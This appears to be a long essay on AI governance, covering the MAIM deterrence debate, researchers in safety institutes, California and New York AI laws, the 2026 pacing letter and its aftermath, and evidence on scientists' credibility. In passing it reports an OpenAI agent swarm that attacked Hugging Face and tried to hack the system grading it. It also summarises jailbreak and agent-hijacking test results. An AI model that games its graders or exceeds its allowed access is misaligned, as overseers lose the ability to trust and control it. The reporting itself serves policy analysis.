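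In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if rivals destroyed it, so the threat gives it little reason to give up. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project costs 10 units, and stopping before it starts costs nothing. The state races if it expects to gain on average. Rivals can either destroy the project or destroy it and impose a further punishment worth 50 units, such as sanctions or attacks on other industries. If the sabotage fails, the state wins and nobody can punish it. The table shows how likely sabotage must be to succeed before racing stops being worthwhile:

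| Value of winning | Sabotage alone | Sabotage and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 90% | 60% |
| 1,000 units | 99% | 94% |

When the prize is world dominance, even quite reliable sabotage doesn't deter governments from racing. MIRI does no arithmetic but similarly concludes that rivals would probably have to threaten wider punishment, which makes a war more likely. The calculation leaves out governments' attitudes to risk and their expectations about rivals. Governments that dislike risk might stop sooner, as MIRI acknowledges, while a government that expected its rival to race anyway would be more reluctant to stop.

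Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat would force an aggressive state to spend money on protection and steer it towards less risky methods. If the state ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to grab dominance outright.

### Believing the threat and recognising the danger

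A Chinese threat to sabotage American AI would have to remain credible even if America threatened to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and Americans who guessed this would ignore the Chinese threat. Firing missiles at data centres would also be an abnormal response to AI training, which is an ordinary commercial activity today.

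Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that case shows little about what China and the United States would dare to do to each other.

A state willing to attack would still need to know when. The strategy's main candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. Several critics object that a state could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds technical reasons why the line is hard to police. A model trained to program well also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Its developers can't reliably predict how good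 it will be, and they can keep improving it after the main training is over. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identified the crucial role of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of this process. Any line between AI helping with research and AI doing all of it would have to be drawn through work that companies are already doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit by taking down the US power grid. They are right that an uncertain response can deter, but an attack that took down the grid would be obvious, while a state might not know whether its rival's AI research had crossed the line.

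The two sides are closer on what to do about this. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that states might need earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They doubt it, though, because in most projections they know of, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

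### How the proposal has fared

CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre, urged policymakers to carry out the paper's strategy. Mazarr called MAIM probably the most widely discussed proposal for keeping the peace on the way to superintelligence, but he saw little sign that either the United States or China was thinking in those terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports said Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

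By December 2025 the debate was clear enough for somebody to put numbers on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his confidence in each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
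3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but a strategy with many steps can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. Even if each claim were 80% likely, the prediction would be barely more likely than not.

Delaney also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. The original paper had blurred the two, as one of its defenders conceded in a comment. A forum reader who recommended that paper still felt that it presented its authors' wishes as inevitable, as if to make them come true. This is a serious worry in a paper about sabotage, because an official who thinks rivals are bound to attack may attack first.

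Delaney thinks the desirability of MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without a slowdown, and how one values a future shared with China. Forcing a slowdown might justify some risk of escalation if alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause, but that risk is much harder to justify if alignment is easy.

RAND's strategists have moved in the opposite direction from MAIM. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, try not to fall far behind, and make its computing infrastructure and the rest of society harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the systems behind AI more resilient. Mueller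 co-wrote RAND's original critique.

These proposals are hard to combine with MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, and a mixture could be worse than either. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that protects its data centres for ordinary security reasons could end up in that position by accident.

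Mazarr's alternative has a weakness too, because it relies on forecasts about technology that expertise in deterrence does little to support. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, and probably with methods beyond today's language models. That may be right, but if AI research suddenly accelerated, just when promises not to attack mattered, each side might doubt the other's.

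### Why the same proposal was a gaffe in one place and normal in another

In 2023 MIRI's Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an international halt to advanced AI development and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two years later, in an AI forum discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, one commenter recalled others calling this one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. Their evidence was mostly that opponents had made fun of it on Twitter. The commenter thought many people in AI policy would privately admit that force might sometimes be appropriate, but avoided saying so publicly because it would make them look irresponsible.

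This puzzled a participant who works in Washington policy. American officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force. The participant wrote that in Washington, the gaffe would be to call something a major national-security threat and then rule out military action against it.

Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted to stop a project before it did any harm, whereas the officials were talking about retaliation. Yudkowsky also hadn't explained how countries would reach an agreement, track the chips or escalate in stages. Hendrycks and colleagues had begun to address these questions. They put physical attacks near the top of an escalation ladder, above milder measures, which probably made the idea easier for officials to consider, although the attacks would be just as violent.

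The strategists' replies support the Washington participant on how openly force can be discussed, but not on its merits. The critics at RAND discussed strikes on data centres without embarrassment and rejected them as impractical and destabilising. Hendrycks and Khoja report that the critics also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". These criticisms were more useful than mockery because they gave the authors specific objections to answer.

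One participant had worried in 2023 that Yudkowsky's article would make everyone in AI safety look bad. By 2025 this person thought the fear had mostly passed, because people in the field had separate reputations and no longer expected a "veto over each other". Hendrycks benefited from that change because he could propose a policy that many other safety researchers disliked, and they could say why in public.

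### What the authors knew and what they missed

Hendrycks and colleagues made a real technical contribution by identifying automated AI research as a specific activity that might destabilise relations between states, explaining why a secret national project would be hard to protect, and suggesting ways to inspect data centres without revealing much else. A strategist who thought of AI as one more weapon might have focused on the number of chips and overlooked all of this. But some of the best objections also came from technical knowledge, such as MIRI's point that a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research.

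The strategists' main correction was to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mazarr argued that mutual assured destruction kept the peace through the kind of secure retaliation Wohlstetter had worked on. MAIM's policy, by contrast, is to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the parallel was a teaching aid and that MAIM had always been about preemption. That answers the charge of confusion, but the paper still relied on the reputation of a doctrine whose stability comes from secure retaliation, which MAIM lacks.

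Other technical people quickly learned from the specialists. Abecassis tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work, and Wildeford and Delaney built on RAND's critique. They didn't have to become career strategists to write these critiques, but they relied on what career strategists had already written.

It is harder to tell how much Schmidt and Wang contributed. Their names probably brought the paper readers in Washington whom Hendrycks would not have reached alone, and one forum commenter thought the three authors had connections in both American parties. Neither man signed the reply to critics, which Hendrycks wrote with Adam Khoja, a colleague at his centre. Despite its prominent co-authors, the paper drew objections that a deterrence specialist could have raised in draft. A co-author from RAND might have caught the problem with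 the nuclear comparison before publication, but might also have made the paper too cautious to provoke debate.

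## What has direct engagement achieved, and what has it cost?

Few alignment researchers have written a military strategy, as Hendrycks did, but more have taken government jobs, worked on bills, signed letters or run campaigning organisations. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue so that a human judge can see the flaws in each answer. By 2024 Irving was working for the British government and Christiano for the American one, while Amodei was running Anthropic.

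Listing what alignment researchers have done in governance is easier than judging what difference it made, because politicians, companies and events often contributed to the same outcomes. A researcher who campaigns for a law that would have passed anyway has achieved little. Nobody can observe what would have happened without her, so the best clues are who else wanted the law and how much progress they had made before she got involved.

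### Researchers in government institutes

Christiano was well qualified to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and METR had begun as a team at his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. But a month before his appointment in April 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign if he got the job, because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. So the institute lost some goodwill over his appointment before he had started work there.

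In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the Claude test, publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) worked in most cases. The institute also studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as an email. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the testers' best new attack 81%, so testing with only the existing attacks would have made the agent look much safer than it was.

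Much of this would probably have happened under another head of safety. President Biden had ordered the government to develop tests for AI models before Christiano arrived, the leading companies had promised in 2023 to allow outside testing, and Britain had already started. Christiano is more likely to have affected how good the tests were, since few people had ever run any. He could not protect the institute's mandate, which the Trump administration changed in 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the institute's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

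Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK's institute. The institute had grown out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, so it too would have existed without him. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models, which several other testing organisations now use. It has also worked on alignment. In 2025 its researchers published a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is honest enough to deploy, and the institute launched its fund for outside alignment research.

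Irving's influence is easier to see than Christiano's, because a security body without alignment researchers would have been unlikely to spend public money on the theory of debate. But ministers also had to allow it. The American institute had a comparable researcher in a similar job but never set up such a fund. This compares only two countries, but it suggests that a researcher in government can achieve about as much as political leaders will allow.

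### MIRI's change of mission

MIRI did technical research for most of its history, but in 2024 it put policy and communications first. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives its reasons. MIRI had come to believe that an extinction-scale catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research, so it decided to inform policymakers and the public and try to mobilise a response.

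This is an unusual conclusion to draw from pessimism about alignment. Similar pessimism led Ben Pace to favour technical work. MIRI thinks that halting AI development before a solution is needed could also lead to a good outcome. Suppose researchers have a 2% chance of solving alignment in time, and governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to a halt that lasts for decades. Raising either chance by half would add 1 percentage point to the first or 2.5 to the second. By the same reasoning, someone who gives alignment a 50% chance would favour technical work.

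MIRI also chose to be blunt, and gave three reasons. First, plenty of organisations were already building coalitions and making compromises, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. Second, audiences were tired of ordinary political talk and could tell when they were being manipulated. Third, the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message could motivate anyone to take them. The first reason is another argument from comparative advantage, this time about campaigning.

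A year later Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI's new technical governance team produced *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the critique of MAIM, and a draft international agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and tracks advanced chips. No government has adopted it, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends it as one of two models for a deal with China.

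Other groups would have called for a halt even if MIRI hadn't. The draft agreement is harder to replace, because working out what inspectors should count requires people who understand both chips and AI training. MIRI estimates that it gave up little to write the draft.

The same LessWrong post reports a small success for a similar approach in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote to members of Parliament without any existing contacts, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on the extinction risk from AI. The post concludes that people who dismissed this kind of outreach were badly wrong. The campaign does show that politicians will listen. But those who accepted a meeting were probably more interested than those who did not, and signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting for a law that companies oppose.

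Blunt campaigners may also be less candid than they seem. A commenter under the post argued that those calling for a halt avoid the question of whose values a powerful AI should eventually serve, because it would divide their supporters. In this commenter's experience, outsiders notice the omission and assume a sinister motive. Yudkowsky once kept quiet about the same question to preserve a sense of common purpose, so MIRI may not have changed as much as its public style suggests.

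### Three state laws

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of alignment researchers helping to write a law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre was one of its official sponsors, the outside groups that help develop a bill and argue for it. Two successor laws passed, with weaker requirements:

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
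|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies as SB 53 |
| What they must do | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage, be able to shut a model down, hire auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
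| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 divided computer scientists. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked the governor to sign it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller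 ones.

Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded that sold AI safety tools, after critics pointed out that it might gain customers from the bill.

Wiener had published an outline of an AI safety bill in 2023, before the sponsors were officially involved, so California would probably have debated such a bill without them, though probably one less concerned with catastrophe. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would advise him on what to do instead. Their report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around them. The vetoed bill therefore seems to have helped produce SB 53, though the new law left out the duty to take reasonable care, which the sponsors had most wanted.

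SB 53 also changed less than its supporters might have hoped, because the leading companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The law lets the state punish a company that breaks its own framework, and it protects employees who report a danger. Alignment researchers contributed more to the frameworks than to the law. METR's team developed the idea in 2023, while still part of Christiano's nonprofit, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. Legislators could require such documents in 2025 partly because researchers had already worked out what they should contain.

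New York's law followed a similar course. Assembly member Alex Bores, who trained as a computer scientist, sponsored a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but by June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, thought laws of this kind were not enough. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency rules and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology.

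### The July 2026 letter

The next attempt relied on the number and seniority of its signatories. By July 29, 2026, a day after its release, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures from employees of AI companies, and by September 19 it had 1,386. The letter was only partly a case of staff pressuring their bosses, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief research officer, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

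John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment that he signed because the statement helps to create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If each company would prefer that both slow down, and races only because it expects the other to, a public statement by both companies' senior researchers could change what they do, provided that each can check on the other. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, learning that the rival is worried changes nothing. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who signed later, warned that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

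The day after the letter came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. On September 12, Amodei published an essay that called for a slower pace and took its title from the letter. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the general idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The letter was probably not the main cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had sacrificed individual members for the good of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Executives would have known about both developments without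 the letter. It may have made it safer for them to speak, since each could point to colleagues and competitors who had already said something similar.

The government did less. Gold (2026) reported on September 25, in *View: White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, that President Trump said AI should stay "exactly where it is". Four days later, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

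In early October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The appointment partly satisfied people who want security officials to handle AI strategy, and it followed a season in which alignment researchers had campaigned harder than ever. This fits the pattern Landau-Taylor describes, though there is no sign that the letter caused the appointment.

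Congress may still act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the Democrats who take control in January could push a bill through even if the White House resists. If they do, voters' unhappiness about AI will probably have mattered more than the 1,386 signatures, although the signatures could affect the bill's contents.

### Amodei's proposals

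Amodei has more power than any other former safety researcher in this story, and a larger financial interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
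- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei could start on some of this without waiting for Congress. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry. The company also delayed its next large training run by six weeks and promised to try a 14-day waiting period. A researcher who only advised the company could not have ordered any of these measures.

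Lifland and his colleagues estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These medians are uncertain and come from one group's model, but they suggest that one company acting alone would gain much less time than a law could by binding every company.

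Lifland thinks even the law would be too weak. He supports the first three principles, but believes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both men have spent years on AI safety, so an official who trusted "the AI safety experts" would still have to choose between them.

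Amodei hopes that a successful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the AI race itself. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that running both races at once is a bad trade if even Anthropic's own standards are too low. Anyone who credits Amodei with the waiting period should therefore also consider whatever his company did to make it necessary.

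### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the rules impose fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

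The arithmetic is right if the rules apply to every company. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. But the California and New York laws mostly avoid this problem because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei addresses his principles to frontier companies. A waiting period would also most burden the company with the best model, which is often Anthropic. Exempting smaller developers has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

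Better evidence for Sacks's suspicion came from a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that the bill would have overridden some state AI laws, although Anthropic had broadly opposed such overrides. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of Congress. He thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and it looked to him as if Anthropic's business interests had won.

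Anthropic's head of federal affairs gave a more innocent explanation, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). A few congressional offices had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company soon promised to revise the draft. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

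Outside critics may deserve some credit for that. They understood the technology and the drafting well enough to see what the bill would do, and they did not work for the company that wrote it. If Anthropic had been Congress's only source of technical advice, lawmakers might have assumed that the field agreed with the draft.

Meanwhile, politicians were losing patience with the companies, and Curi quotes complaints from both parties. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody can trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. Administration officials were angry that Amodei had attended a White House gathering in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused incidents on government websites. Anthropic told the government about the incidents on October 8, and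 says it did so once its reviews were complete.

Most of these complaints are about executives who alternate between promises and warnings, disclose bad news late, or stand to gain from what they propose. They are not about technical advice. But a lawmaker who distrusts Anthropic's chief executive may also distrust the company's alignment researchers.

### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to slow down also run a legal risk. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on September 12, when the other leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter and quote its line about competitive pressure (Huamani, 2026,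 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The second point matters for researchers because American courts have held since the 1960s that competitors may generally petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The July signatories did this, so their letter is probably lawful in itself, though the plaintiffs could still use it to show what the companies were thinking.

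Private cooperation is more legally exposed. If alignment researchers at two companies want to agree on a test result that would make both pause, their lawyers now have a concrete reason to object. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and wanted the government to mediate such talks, or at least allow them. The suit may fail, but it can discourage cooperation while it lasts. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also takes AI risk seriously. He says AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies are allowed to control its safety through private agreements.

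### Winga's warning about partisan politics

Max Winga of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, thinks nearly all safety researchers would do more good by dropping their research and warning the world. In his view, the research often makes AI more capable and helps reckless companies look responsible. When he argues against experts leaving their lane, he is objecting only to partisanship, which he thinks invites retaliation and makes people argue about the experts' politics instead of their warnings.

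Winga says that if a politician asks whether a ban would hurt the economy, an expert should show that she knows the main positions and then explain where the risk from AI comes in, without giving her own view of economic policy. He has found that people at the top of politics respect this. He also suggests persuading public figures with many different political views to take up the cause, since their followers already trust them.

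The court record only partly supports his main example, the Department of War's attack on Anthropic. Anthropic's limit on weapons rested on a technical judgement, and a non-partisan company could have refused the same terms and criticised the same officials. Anthropic's reputation among Republicans may have made the punishment harsher, but it doesn't explain the dispute itself.

Experts also have limited control over whether an issue becomes partisan. One forum commenter argued that AI would become partisan once enough voters cared about it, whatever safety researchers did, and that it would be better to pass useful bills while few people were paying attention. Politicians have their own reasons to make AI partisan sooner. Curi quotes Senator Chris Murphy, who wants Democrats to make an issue of the AI industry's political money.

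Individuals can at least decide whether to support a candidate publicly. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, the alignment researcher urges readers to donate to a candidate, but tells those who might want to work in government to read first about how donating could affect their careers. Federal law makes donations of more than $200 public, so even a small donation could make a researcher who hopes for a post like Christiano's unacceptable to the next administration.

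### Experiments on scientists' credibility

Social scientists have tested whether advocacy makes people trust scientists less, mostly using climate change and the pandemic. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of evidence to the endorsement of a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

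The experiment could have missed a modest drop in the scientist's average rating. With about 206 people in each group, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between any two groups. A drop of that size would move the average rating from the 50th percentile of individual ratings to about the 39th. Ordinary advocacy therefore probably has a smaller effect than that, but not necessarily zero. The nuclear result suggests that which policy a scientist advocates matters more than whether they advocate at all, perhaps because many people disliked the nuclear policy or did not expect a climate scientist to support it.

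Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) found that partisan endorsement did much more damage. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and lowered trust in scientists generally. When Zhang offered them articles about vaccines, it also cut the number who requested articles from *Nature* by more than a third. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were not statistically significant. The endorsement had little effect on participants' opinions of the candidates.

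Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, analysed the Twitter posts of about 98,000 scientists and found substantial political expression. They then had about 4,000 Americans rate invented academics whose posts differed in their politics. Respondents found the neutral academics most credible. The stronger the political posts, the lower they rated both the academics and their research, and the drop was largest among those with opposing politics.

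In a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. People who want this in general may still object when a particular scientist supports something they oppose.

### How far this applies to AI

American opinion on climate change had been split along party lines for years before Kotcher's experiment, so many participants already had opinions of climate scientists. Opinion on AI is less settled, so an alignment researcher might have more to lose from a bad first impression, or more freedom to make a good one. The climate results don't show which is true.

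The experiments also tested a different audience. Their participants were ordinary citizens who saw a scientist once, whereas alignment researchers mostly need the trust of a few hundred officials, legislators and aides. These people meet advocates every day and may think no worse of someone for being one. They may also deal with the same researcher for years, and they will remember if a bill did something other than what the researcher had said.

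The scientist in Kotcher's experiment had no ties to a company either. Many alignment researchers work for an AI company or own shares in one, so listeners may suspect self-interest whether the researchers recommend more regulation or less. The SB 1047 critics who attacked Hendrycks complained more about his start-up than about his having an opinion. None of the three experiments measures this suspicion, which may do researchers more harm than advocacy does. Researchers can reduce it by working somewhere else.

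Even with these differences, the ranking of these activities by how much they reduce public trust is unlikely to be reversed for AI. Explaining what a test can detect should reduce trust in a researcher very little. Supporting a specific bill will probably reduce it little if the audience finds the bill reasonable, and more if the bill sounds extreme, as a worldwide halt still does to many people. Endorsing a candidate reduces trust the most, and Zhang's results suggest that it persuades very few people. A researcher might still donate to the sponsor of a bill she cares about, because money can help win an election even when an endorsement persuades nobody.

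Engagement can put more than public trust at risk. When powerful people dislike technical advice, giving it can harm the adviser more than a campaign speech would. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after giving the government advice it had asked for, and Anthropic lost its federal business partly over a judgement about what its own model could safely do.

Direct engagement can harm people who take no part in it. Kotcher found no sign that one scientist's support for a policy reduced trust in climate scientists as a group, whereas *Nature*'s endorsement made Trump supporters trust scientists in general less. An alignment researcher who argues for a bill is mostly risking her own reputation. If she endorses a candidate on behalf of the field, she may also damage the reputations of colleagues who never agreed to it, including those who have to work with whoever wins.
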